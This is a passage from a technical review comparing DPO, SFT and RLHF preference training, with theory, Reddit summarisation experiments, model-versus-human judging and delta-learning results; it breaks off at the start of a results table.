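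To show that DPO lacks correspondence, they give an example with three answers, to which the reference model assigns 10%, 50% and 40%. The first beats the second 90% of the time, and the second beats the third 60% of the time. A model that assigns them 60%, 7% and 33% has a DPO loss of 0.59, while one that assigns 56%, 43% and 1% has a loss of 0.64. The model with the lower loss has a slightly lower win rate (69% against 70%) and slightly more drift. These gaps are small, but they occur even though the compared answers are drawn from the models themselves. With a fixed set of pairs, the mismatch can be much larger. Win rate is therefore a better basis than loss for choosing between DPO checkpoints, because the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the best one.

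### Too few pairs

Most preference datasets have one comparison per pair of answers, so if A would beat B 80% of the time, the data usually record only that A won. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that an observed win rate of 100% implies an infinite reward gap. Dividing that gap by beta leaves it infinite, so DPO's loss is lowest when B has zero probability, whatever the value of beta. Extra comparisons reduce this problem slowly. If A's true win rate is 80%, three comparisons will all favour A about half the time.

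Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three answers, comparing each pair once. One answer won both of its comparisons, and after 18,000 training steps DPO had given it essentially all the probability at every beta they tried. They suggest RLHF may suffer less because developers usually regularise its reward model, which keeps it from fitting the infinite gap. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward in DPO's end point with the average win probability, which cannot exceed 1, so beta keeps its effect.

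SFT has this problem too, because its loss is lowest at 100% A if the only pair for a prompt has A as the chosen answer. The 65% in the worked example and the rule that SFT can at most double a probability hold only if the model sees many pairs for each prompt or generalises across similar prompts. With few pairs and long training, both methods become far more extreme than their ideal end points.

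SFT moves probability to the chosen answer, but DPO does not have to. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analysed DPO on a finite set of pairs in which no answer appears twice. They proved that the loss approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every rejected answer approaches zero and every chosen answer keeps some probability, however little. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to answers outside the data. Beta affects how fast training approaches these solutions but not what they are. The proof gives every answer its own parameter, so training on one answer teaches the model nothing about similar ones. Real models do generalise, but Fisch and colleagues argue that the setting is still close to reality because models have billions of parameters and the training data contain very few comparisons per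 prompt.

### Answers missing from the data

Even unlimited comparisons leave DPO's end point open if they never include some of the answers. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C a third each, but all the pairs compare A with B. At a beta of 1, DPO only requires A to be four times as likely as B. These three models therefore have the same DPO loss:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0% |
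| 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 4% | 1% | 95% |

*C2-DPO* (2025) describes the same freedom in general terms, including the extreme case where both probabilities are almost zero. SFT doesn't have this freedom. Because A wins 80% of these comparisons, SFT ends at 80% for A, 20% for B and 0% for C, as in the first row of the table. The model then never gives C, which is safe if C is a bad answer but rules out the best answer if C is better than both A and B.

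DPO's loss has many solutions, and which one training finds depends on the starting point, the learning rate and how the network generalises. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers during training and found that it declined steadily under DPO, so probability was moving to answers outside the data. Gui and colleagues saw the same shift with a version of IPO, where the probability tended to go to very long answers.

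### Pairs written by other models

Many public datasets contain answers from models other than the one in training. For SFT, the end point becomes

SFT end point = writer(answer) × 2 × (chance of beating a random answer from the writer)

where writer(answer) is the probability under the model that wrote the pairs. The starting checkpoint has dropped out entirely. SFT improves on the writer, which may be better or worse than the model in training.

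In the two-answer example, suppose the pairs come from a weaker model that produces A 20% of the time. After SFT, the trained model produces A 30% of the time and wins 44% of the time against the original model, so training has made it worse. If the pairs come from a stronger model that produces A 90% of the time, SFT raises the trained model's rate of A to 95% and its win rate to 64%. DPO at a beta of 1 ends at 80% A and a 59% win rate in both cases, because it learns only that A beats B 80% of the time. In theory, then, SFT can beat DPO at moderate drift when the answers come from a better model, and DPO can still improve a model using answers worse than its own. Consistent with this, Geng and colleagues found that SFT harmed Llama models when they trained them on the output of weaker models.

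DPO still depends partly on the writer of the answers. The prediction for DPO assumes that the pairs include every answer that matters and that the reference model gives each a reasonable probability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that the reward implied by DPO is poorly calibrated for answers to which the reference model gives very low probability, and undefined for those to which it gives zero probability.

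### Preferences that no single reward explains

People's preferences can form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. No set of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. SFT's formula still holds, because it uses only W. DPO arrives at the best-fitting rewards, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that it still reaches the same end point as RLHF does with those rewards, provided they are finite.

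This matters less if the reference model wrote both answers. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the best-fitting rewards rank answers in the same order as W. DPO at a low beta therefore still moves towards the answer that most often beats the reference model. If the pairs come from elsewhere, the fitted rewards depend on which answers the dataset compares most often.

When a model cannot represent every distribution, uneven comparisons can cause DPO to lower the average reward, even if a true reward exists. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, constructed a case with three answers that have rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and are equally likely under the reference model. The model has a single adjustable parameter, and raising the probability of the first answer necessarily lowers that of the second. If nearly all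 comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the probability of the first and therefore lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward. At a beta of 1, the average reward falls from 1.00 to 0.85.

Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, whose average reward cannot fall below the reference model's in their analysis. But SFT on the same pairs would fail in the same way, with an average reward of 0.86. The example therefore shows a risk of training a rigid model on uneven data, and gives no reason to prefer SFT. It is also unclear how often models with billions of parameters are rigid in this way.

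### Testing the predictions

Zhang and Ranganath tested their formula under close to ideal conditions. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on all the answers in a dataset, both chosen and rejected, so that the starting model resembled the source of the pairs. A trained judge model relabelled the pairs and also scored the final models, which removed any disagreement between the training labels and the test. SFT gained about as much as the formula predicted. DPO did too at higher values of beta, but fell short at lower ones.

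RLHF fell further short of the theoretical prediction. Its win rate should have kept rising as beta fell, but on OpenAssistant conversations it rose from 58% at a beta of 1 to 67% at 0.1, then dropped to 64% at 0.01 and 62% at 0.001. Replacing the learned reward model with the judge did not help, so the researchers attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of the optimisation. Each win rate comes from only 100 prompts, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

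Gui and colleagues found a much worse result for SFT. They also used a version of Pythia-2.8B, sampled eight answers to each prompt, and ran SFT on the best one. Theory predicts a win rate of 89%, but they saw only a marginal improvement over the starting model. Methods that also used the worst of the eight answers did far better. The two studies are compatible if SFT moves slowly towards its end point, because a small predicted gain is easier to reach than a large one. The rejected answers may then help mainly by letting the model learn more from a limited number of examples, a benefit that is missing from a theory that assumes unlimited data. An experiment could test this by adding progressively more pairs from the starting checkpoint and checking whether DPO's lead over SFT at equal drift shrinks.

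Other predictions can be tested with less data. Researchers can compare the methods at equal drift, where theory predicts nearly equal win rates. They can keep the starting checkpoint fixed and change which model wrote the pairs, which should affect SFT more than DPO. They can also record the probabilities of both answers during training to see whether DPO is moving probability to answers outside the data. The two-thirds ceiling is harder to test because it applies only if the starting checkpoint wrote the pairs and the same judge labelled them and scored the results. An SFT model that wins 70% of the time on a public dataset therefore does not contradict it.

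## Reddit summaries judged by people and by models

Since 2020, researchers have compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts. The first large experiment did much to establish preference training, but its supervised model was trained on ordinary human-written summaries, not on the preference data. A 2023 experiment used the same data and also tested SFT on the preferred summaries.

### The task and the comparisons

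Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary labelled TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from an existing set of about three million such posts. They kept only posts that came from forums a general reader can follow and had summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, or roughly 20 to 35 words. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. The narrow range of lengths limits how much a model can gain just by writing longer summaries.

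The model must write a summary of fewer than 48 tokens that conveys a Reddit post to somebody who cannot read it. Paid labellers made 64,832 comparisons between summaries. They first wrote what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post. They then marked which one was better, and how confident they were, on a nine-point scale. Most pairs received only one judgement. When two labellers judged the same pair, they agreed 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on a separate sample, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the difficulty of the task.

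The pairs came from many sources, which matters for SFT on the chosen answers. According to Stiennon and colleagues' counts for each combination of sources, about 44% of the comparisons included the human-written summary. More than half involved only human-written summaries and samples from two early supervised models, which had 750 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

Researchers had more often tested summarisation on news articles, but copying works too well there. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary. Copying does poorly on Reddit posts, so a better model has more room to improve on it. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) write in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that the task is popular because short posts and summaries make training faster, and because bad summaries have recognisable faults, such as leaving out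 the main point or making things up. Stiennon and colleagues also published their comparisons, so later researchers could train on the same pairs without hiring labellers.

### The 2020 experiment

Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned models similar to GPT-3 on the human-written summaries, then applied RLHF using the comparisons and PPO. To measure quality, they had labellers compare each model's summary with the human-written summary of the same post.

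Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They preferred summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model about 70% of the time, although summary length explains about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

The supervised model's 43% is not far below the roughly 50% that a perfect imitator of the human writers would score, since its summaries would be as good as theirs. Extra parameters mostly bring a model closer to that level. A model can do somewhat better at temperature 0, where it writes its most probable summary instead of a typical one, and one supervised model did beat the human-written summaries on news articles. But the result for SFT depends heavily on how well Reddit users summarise their own posts. The experiment shows that people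 can recognise better summaries than those users write and that a model can learn from such judgements, but not how SFT would do with better summaries to copy.

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers tried at least seven learning rates for each supervised model and chose the best temperature, which was 0 for all models. They accidentally trained the supervised models at a lower numerical precision than the RLHF models, but estimate that this hurt performance less than a 20% reduction in model size would.

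To find out what had improved, they asked labellers to rate summaries from 1 to 7 on four scales:

- **Coverage:** how much of the important information in the post the summary includes.
- **Accuracy:** whether the post supports what the summary states. Any unsupported detail, however small, limited the score to 5.
- **Coherence:** how easy the summary is to understand on its own.
- **Overall quality:** how well the summary represents the post.

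The RLHF models scored higher than the supervised ones on all four measures, with the largest gain in coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries. One example in the paper is a post by a man about to cycle to the beach for his first ever date. The supervised model's summary mentions a date at the beach and asks what to bring. The RLHF model's summary also mentions that it is his first date, that they will cycle there and that he is nervous.

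### The missing baselines

This experiment has the added-stage design, so it cannot separate the effect of the contrast from that of the extra data and training. The added stage used tens of thousands of human judgements and, for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning, equivalent to running 320 graphics processors for a day.

Two other baselines would have helped. The first is SFT on the chosen summaries, which would have used the labellers' judgements without contrasting chosen summaries with rejected ones. The paper doesn't report this baseline, although the data for it already existed. The second is SFT on new summaries by skilled writers, using as much paid labour as the comparisons had taken. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison required this second baseline but say they couldn't afford it, because the comparisons had already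 taken thousands of hours of labelling. Raghavendra and colleagues later compared the methods on summarisation with a fixed budget.

For a developer, the more serious gap is the lack of a baseline fine-tuned on summaries that took as much labour to write as the comparisons took to collect. Writing a good summary takes longer than choosing between two, so the same money buys fewer examples, but each could be much better than what Reddit users wrote for free. The 2020 results don't show whether the better quality would outweigh the smaller number.

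### Transfer to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their Reddit models on news articles without further training. Labellers again rated overall quality from 1 to 7. All the models in this table have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the summary | Quality | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, shown examples in the prompt | 4.60 | 142 |
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 4.41 | 127 |
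| SFT on Reddit summaries, then RLHF | 5.25 | 175 |
| SFT on news summaries | 5.40 | 300 |
| Human-written news summary | 5.54 | 314 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

After SFT on Reddit summaries, this model scored slightly lower on news than the pretrained model, though at 1.3 billion parameters SFT raised the score slightly. RLHF added 0.84 points, bringing the score close to that of a model fine-tuned on news summaries. The RLHF summaries were 48 characters longer on average, which would account for 0.2 to 0.4 points of this gain, depending on which of the two models' ratings we use to estimate the effect of length.

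A plausible explanation is that the model learned from SFT to write like a Reddit user, and learned from the comparisons something more general about what makes a summary useful. Human-written news summaries are an odd standard, however, because the article's opening sentences easily beat them. In a check of 20 articles where labellers strongly preferred the opening, 13 of the human-written summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information not in the article. News sites write these summaries for readers who have already seen the headline.

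Rafailov and colleagues tested the same transfer in 2023 with DPO and PPO. At temperature 0, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written news summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. They gave no figure for SFT, so the result suggests only that DPO's gains transfer at least as well as PPO's.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, studied transfer more broadly, using two base models and testing instruction following as well as summarisation. RLHF generalised better than SFT to new inputs, and its advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data. But RLHF also made the outputs much less diverse on several measures, as theory predicts when beta is low. This loss may not matter to someone who wants one good summary of a post, but a user who asks for ten story ideas would notice it.

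### SFT on the chosen summaries

Rafailov and colleagues ran the missing test of SFT on chosen answers, which they called Preferred-FT. Using the comparisons from 2020, they trained the same fine-tuned GPT-J model with each of PPO, DPO and Preferred-FT, then used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with the human-written ones.

Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the GPT-J model it started from, whereas DPO reached a win rate of about 61% and PPO about 57%. DPO also reached a higher maximum win rate than best-of-N sampling with a reward model.

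This is much better evidence for the value of the contrast than the 2020 results. All three methods started from the same checkpoint and used the same human judgements, and SFT on the better summaries brought almost no improvement. But the source of the pairs put SFT at a disadvantage. GPT-J has about 6 billion parameters, while many of the chosen summaries came from models with 1.3 billion or fewer. Others were human-written summaries of the kind GPT-J had already learned to imitate. Copying either kind may therefore have taught GPT-J little, whereas DPO depends less on who wrote the pairs.

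Disagreement between labellers also limits what SFT could have gained. The formula in the previous section gives SFT a win rate of 0.5 plus twice the variance of W, an answer's chance of beating a random answer from the same model. We can estimate the highest possible variance from how often labellers agree:

1. If a share h of people prefer the first summary in a pair, two people agree with probability h² + (1 − h)².
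2. An average agreement of 72% means that h has a variance of 0.11 across pairs.
3. Each pair contains two answers, and W describes only one of them, so its variance is at most half of this, or 0.055.
4. The highest possible win rate is therefore 0.5 + 2 × 0.055 = 61%.

If each pair came from a single model and training were ideal, this is the most SFT could achieve on average against the models that wrote the pairs. Against a stronger starting checkpoint, such as GPT-J, the gain would be smaller and could easily be zero.

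A comparison at equal drift, with new pairs from the GPT-J model itself, would be a fairer test.

### GPT-4 compared with human judges

The 61% and 57% both come from GPT-4's judgements. To check those judgements, Rafailov and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a background in computer science, who each judged 25 pairs of summaries. Each pair compared a summary from PPO at temperature 0 with one from DPO, the starting SFT model or PPO at temperature 1. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, once with instructions to value concision and once without.

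| Opponent of PPO at temperature 0 | Human judgements | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 asked for concision | Win rate, GPT-4 not asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

DPO led SFT by 15 points when people judged the summaries, by 20 when GPT-4 judged them, and by 22 when GPT-4's prompt also asked for concision. Relying on GPT-4 alone would therefore have overstated DPO's lead by about a third to a half.

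Most of the extra gap arises because GPT-4 chose the SFT summaries less often than the volunteers did. With the request for concision, its win rate for SFT was 11 points below the human one, but for DPO it was only 4 points below. Yet GPT-4 agreed with individual volunteers more often on the SFT pairs (79%) than on the DPO pairs (67%). Disagreements change a win rate only if they don't cancel out. On the SFT pairs, GPT-4 and the volunteers disagreed about 26 times, and in roughly 20 of these cases the volunteer chose the SFT summary and GPT-4 chose the PPO one. An imbalance this large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. On the DPO pairs, the roughly 90 disagreements split more evenly, at about 50 to 40.

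GPT-4 also gave all three opponents lower win rates than people did, so it may simply have favoured the PPO summaries. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that it preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did unless the prompt asked for concision. The difference of 7 points between the two gaps has a standard error of about 5, so the samples are too small to establish that a GPT-4 judge always exaggerates the advantage of preference training over SFT.

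The SFT model in this human study is the starting checkpoint, not Preferred-FT, so only GPT-4's judgments support the finding that SFT on chosen summaries adds nothing. If GPT-4 underrates SFT summaries in general, this should affect Preferred-FT and its starting checkpoint about equally. Their near-tie is therefore probably more reliable than the size of DPO's lead over both.

Huang and colleagues reproduced the 2020 work with Pythia models of three sizes, using four random seeds for each, and had GPT-3.5 rather than human labellers compare the summaries with human-written ones. Their best PPO model, with 6.9 billion parameters, won nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for a model of similar size judged by human labellers in 2020. The new model may be better, but the change of judge could also explain the difference. The reward model used to train it matched GPT-3.5's choices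 on about 77% of pairs, but matched the human labels in the validation data on only about 69%. PPO may therefore have pushed the model towards summaries that GPT-3.5 rates somewhat higher than people do.

### DPO and separate reward models

DPO beat PPO in the 2023 experiment, but *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons from universities, companies and open-source developers in which online methods, such as PPO, beat offline ones, such as DPO. Online methods train a reward model and use it to score new answers that the language model writes during training, while offline methods use only a fixed set of preference pairs.

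This is surprising, because a reward model learns from the same pairs and cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO should reach the same solution, regardless of how many pairs there are or which answers they cover. The proof assumes perfect optimisation, a language model that can represent the solution, and a reward model that can express the same set of rewards as the language model.

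They used Reddit summaries to look for the reason that practice differs. They trained Pythia models from one SFT checkpoint, gave the reward model and offline DPO the same pairs, and used the DPO loss for the online method too. A difference between the two could not then come from the starting checkpoint, the human data or the loss. Their evidence counts against three common explanations, at least as the whole story:

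- Online training keeps the model closer to the reference model.
- New samples make the optimisation itself easier.
- Reward models can learn from a wider range of data than language models can.

They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A limited number of pairs may be enough to learn a simple judge, but not to learn directly how to write well. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider models that would do well under a simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible models. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they trained reward models and DPO models on the same Reddit pairs in the same order, the reward models were better at predicting held-out human choices at all three sizes and with every seed.

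Neither study tested SFT on the chosen summaries, but Swamy and colleagues proved a related result about a method called SPIN. It treats a good example as the chosen answer and a sample from the model itself as the rejected one, without anyone comparing the two. If SPIN uses a linear loss instead of DPO's logistic loss, its average training step is the same as SFT's.

This is because a model's probabilities always sum to one. Suppose a model gives answer A 65% of the time and answer B 35%, and a small training step moves one percentage point from B to A. The log-probability of A rises by 0.015 and that of B falls by 0.029. Weighted by how often the model gives each answer, the changes are +0.010 and −0.010, which cancel. Training a model to lower the probability of its own randomly drawn samples therefore has no effect on average.

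With the linear loss, an unjudged sample from the model adds only noise to SFT. This helps explain why the labellers' work matters. A rejected summary is useful because somebody judged it worse than another. The result does not hold exactly for ordinary DPO, whose logistic loss weights pairs unequally.

### Feedback from a language model

Human comparisons are expensive, so many developers now use a language model to produce them. Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, compared SFT and DPO on such data, which they call FeedSum. They took 14,000 documents from seven sources, including news, medical papers, government reports, interviews and meetings, but not Reddit. Thirteen models summarised the documents, and Llama 3 Instruct with 70 billion parameters scored the results on three scales:

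- **Faithfulness:** the share of sentences in the summary that are factually correct according to the document.
- **Completeness:** the share of key facts that the summary covers. A model extracts these facts from the human-written summary.
- **Conciseness:** the share of sentences in the summary that contain a key fact.

For DPO, a chosen summary had to average at least 80% across the three scales, and a rejected summary of the same document had to score at least 20 points lower. This produced about 92,000 pairs. For SFT, the researchers used one summary per document, either the human-written one or the best of the thirteen models' summaries by some criterion. Their main SFT model, SFT-best, was trained on the summary with the highest average score, which is more selective than training on every chosen summary.

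All the models started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct. The table gives scores in percent, and the average covers only the three scales used in the feedback. "New wording" is the share of word sequences in the summary that don't appear in the document.

| Training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 | 63.2 | 69.6 |
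| SFT on human-written summaries | 77.4 | 49.6 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 51.6 |
| SFT-best | 89.4 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 67.2 | 58.8 |
| DPO | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 69.1 |

DPO raised the average by about 10 points, and SFT-best raised it by 4. Song and colleagues also include new wording in the average when they compare the methods, and SFT-best then raises it only from 64.8 to 65.1. So whether SFT helped a little or not at all depends on whether copying from the document counts as a fault.

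SFT on human-written summaries made the model more concise but less faithful. News is one of the seven sources here, so this fits a 2020 finding that human-written news summaries often contain facts missing from the article. A model that imitates such summaries learns to add unsupported details.

The training settings favoured DPO, which ran for 6,000 updates while SFT ran for 3,000, both with 32 examples per update. DPO therefore went through its 92,000 pairs about twice, while SFT went through its 14,000 summaries about seven times. A smaller DPO run in the same paper is a better comparison because it used 13,000 pairs and 3,000 updates. It averaged 70.7, against 67.2 for SFT-best, which is about half the lead of the larger run, although DPO still processed two summaries per example.

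Song and colleagues attribute the copying to SFT's use of a single summary per document. But SFT can use several, and the way they selected the summaries may be a better explanation. A sentence copied from the document is always faithful to it, so the highest-scoring summaries may contain more copied text. SFT trains the model to imitate everything about a summary, including this. DPO is less likely to teach copying if the rejected summaries contain about as much copied text as the chosen ones.

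The quality of the feedback affected the results even more than the choice between SFT and DPO. The researchers repeated DPO with the same number of pairs but simpler scoring. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave each summary a single score from 1 to 5, DPO averaged 62.8, slightly below the starting checkpoint. When the 70-billion-parameter model scored the summaries on the same scale, DPO averaged 66.2, below SFT-best with the detailed scores. Simple scoring mostly favoured summaries from large language models over those from older systems, so the pairs probably gave the model little new information.

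Because the same scoring method selected the training pairs and graded the final models, the DPO model may have learned some of the judge's biases. Song and colleagues report similar trends with GPT-4o as the judge. They also paid people to check 70 summaries from each of six models for factual errors and key facts. The average human score rose from 77.4 for the starting checkpoint to 87.9 after DPO, so the improvement is not just an artefact of the model judge. The human evaluation did not include any SFT models, so, as with Preferred-FT in 2023, only model judges have compared DPO with SFT on the preferred summaries.

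## Training on identical pairs: when the rejected answers help

In the experiments on summaries, SFT on the preferred summaries gained much less than DPO, probably in part because weaker models had written many of them. Geng and colleagues deliberately trained models on pairs in which even the chosen answer was usually no better than what the model could already write. Their delta learning hypothesis is that preference optimisation can still improve such a model, because it can learn which way to change from the gap between the two answers (the "delta"). In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) concluded that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and the rejected ones have little effect, which appears to contradict this hypothesis.

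### Pairs written by weaker models

Geng and colleagues began with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from many models. They removed all answers generated by models rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between anonymous models. The highest-rated remaining model was Vicuna-33B, at 1091. The two Llama models they trained were rated 1103 and 1176, so the smaller one was only 12 points above Vicuna-33B. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following.

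| Starting checkpoint | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The DPO version of the 8B model scores 8.4 points higher than the SFT version, because DPO raised the original model's score by 0.6 points and SFT lowered it by 7.8. More than half of the drop comes from the two tests of instruction following. After SFT, the model's score fell from 78.2 to 59.9 on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit constraints, and from 24.9 to 8.9 on AlpacaEval 2. Reasoning and coding fell by less than a point each. Much of what the model learned from SFT may therefore have been the style of older chatbots, although its mathematics score also fell by 8.4 points.

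How much SFT worsens the models depends on the training settings, since a low enough learning rate would leave them almost unchanged. The more reliable result is that SFT worsened both models when it used nearly the same pairs that improved them under DPO.

Other teams have seen the same pattern in models that reason at length before answering. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics problems. One epoch of SFT on answers from s1-7B, a weaker reasoning model, made it worse. DPO on the same answers, paired with rejected answers from the still weaker s1-3B, improved it. *Olmo 3* describes a similar test with chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. SFT on them lowered every score, while DPO raised performance once the developers added rejected answers from a weaker model. The developers suspect that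 the model had already learned from better answers during its first round of SFT, which would mean that even a large, capable model's answers can be too weak to copy.

### Counting bold headings

Benchmarks mix many skills, so it is hard to measure exactly how good a chosen answer is. Geng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that defined quality as the number of bold headings in an answer. They asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to answer prompts with an exact number of headings, then trained the same model on 16,384 examples.

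| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings lowered the model's heading count towards three. DPO on the same answers, paired with rejected answers that had two, raised it to 81. The last two rows are controls. When both answers had three headings, the count hardly changed, so DPO does not add headings by itself. When the researchers reversed the pairs, the count fell to about one, lower than in either answer.

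The result of 81 headings also shows that DPO can push a preference too far. In one example, the count rose from 5 to 89 because the model put almost every word in bold. The pairs contain no answers with more than three headings, so the DPO loss does not determine how likely such answers should be. The model generalised from "three is better than two" to "more is better". This generalisation is useful for qualities such as correct reasoning, where more is better, but harmful elsewhere.

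SFT also overshot in one case, with the model averaging 24.6 headings per answer after training on answers with nine. A few answers with bold text throughout could have raised the average.

### A model's own answers

In a third experiment, Geng and colleagues used the model's own answers as the chosen ones, so the chosen answers could be no better than what the model already produced. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 50,000 prompts at temperature 0, and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the rejected answers to the same prompts. Before training, the larger model averaged 63.9 on the eight benchmarks.

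- SFT on its own answers lowered the score to 62.7.
- DPO that preferred its own answers to the smaller model's raised it to 64.3.
- DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

SFT on a model's own random samples should change nothing on average. But answers generated at temperature 0 are the ones the model already tends to give, and training on them makes them even more likely. The researchers suggest that the model overfitted to these answers and lost some of its broader ability.

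DPO's gain of 0.4 points is small enough to be due to chance, although seven of the eight scores rose. The difference of 1.1 points between the two DPO runs is better evidence because both runs used the same answers and loss, and only the labels changed.

### A full training recipe

Geng and colleagues then tested the idea at the scale of a real release, using Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published their data and intermediate checkpoints. To make preference pairs, the developers collected answers from many strong models to about 271,000 prompts and used GPT-4o to score them, at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the answers and did not score the new ones. A small model wrote every chosen answer, and an even smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected answer.

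| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's average score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Many models | 63.0 |

Tülu started at 57.2 on these eleven benchmarks. The best of the cheap datasets matched the expensive one. Its 0.4-point lead means little, because the researchers kept the best of five random seeds. They repeated the comparison with another model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, and again found a near-tie, 55.0 against 54.8.

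Model size was a good substitute for a judge in labelling the pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9, no better than with the size-based labels.

A model that is weak overall can still be strong on a particular test. Qwen 2.5 3B has about the same average score as Tülu, but it scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where Tülu started at 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 could come from copying better mathematics. Instruction following is a clearer case of a model improving after training on answers from one that is worse at the task. Qwen scores 64.0 on IFEval, below Tülu's initial 71.3, yet its answers raised Tülu's score to 78.6. Similarly, Llama 3.2 3B is slightly worse than Tülu at school mathematics, and its answers raised Tülu's score from 76.0 to 81.5.

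### Why the gap can be enough

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their result for logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network. Each model sorts inputs into two classes and is represented by a direction in a space with many dimensions. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one, and each 1.8 degrees of error lowers accuracy by one percentage point. A student with 80% accuracy is therefore 36 degrees off. Suppose it learns from two teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy, which are 54 and 72 degrees off.

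Preference training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, along

direction of better teacher − direction of worse teacher

The better teacher points more towards the truth than the worse one, so the difference between them points partly towards the truth, even though both are worse than the student. The rest of the difference is error, which does most harm when it reinforces the student's own errors. This rarely happens in a space with many dimensions, because unrelated errors are nearly at right angles. In this example, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student if the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

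The possible gain is small, however. If all the errors are independent, the geometry gives a best accuracy of about 80.2%. Moving the student twice as far as this optimum cancels the gain, and unlimited training leaves it at 57%, below both teachers. The proof therefore requires training to stop early.

The proof also doesn't explain why SFT hurt the Llama models. By the same geometry, a student copying the 70% teacher improves at first, to as much as 81.8%, because combining two models with independent errors cancels some of them. It falls to the teacher's 70% only after long training. Contrast has a clearer advantage when the student and both teachers make the same mistakes, because copying a teacher reinforces those mistakes, while subtracting one teacher from the other removes them. Language models learn from similar text and probably share many mistakes, which may be closer to the real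 reason that DPO worked and SFT did not.

### The case for the chosen answers

Pan and colleagues also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They gave each prompt five answers, labelled best, high, medium, low and worst by reward model score. They then trained DPO on different combinations of these answers and averaged three runs of each. Their main experiment used 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. They also ran SFT on the best answers, and a method they call online DPO, which always uses the best answer as the chosen one and a new sample from the model in training as the rejected one. In the table, "average" is the mean of five benchmarks: length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 and tests of knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and school mathematics.

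| Training | Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 12.7 | 54.5 |
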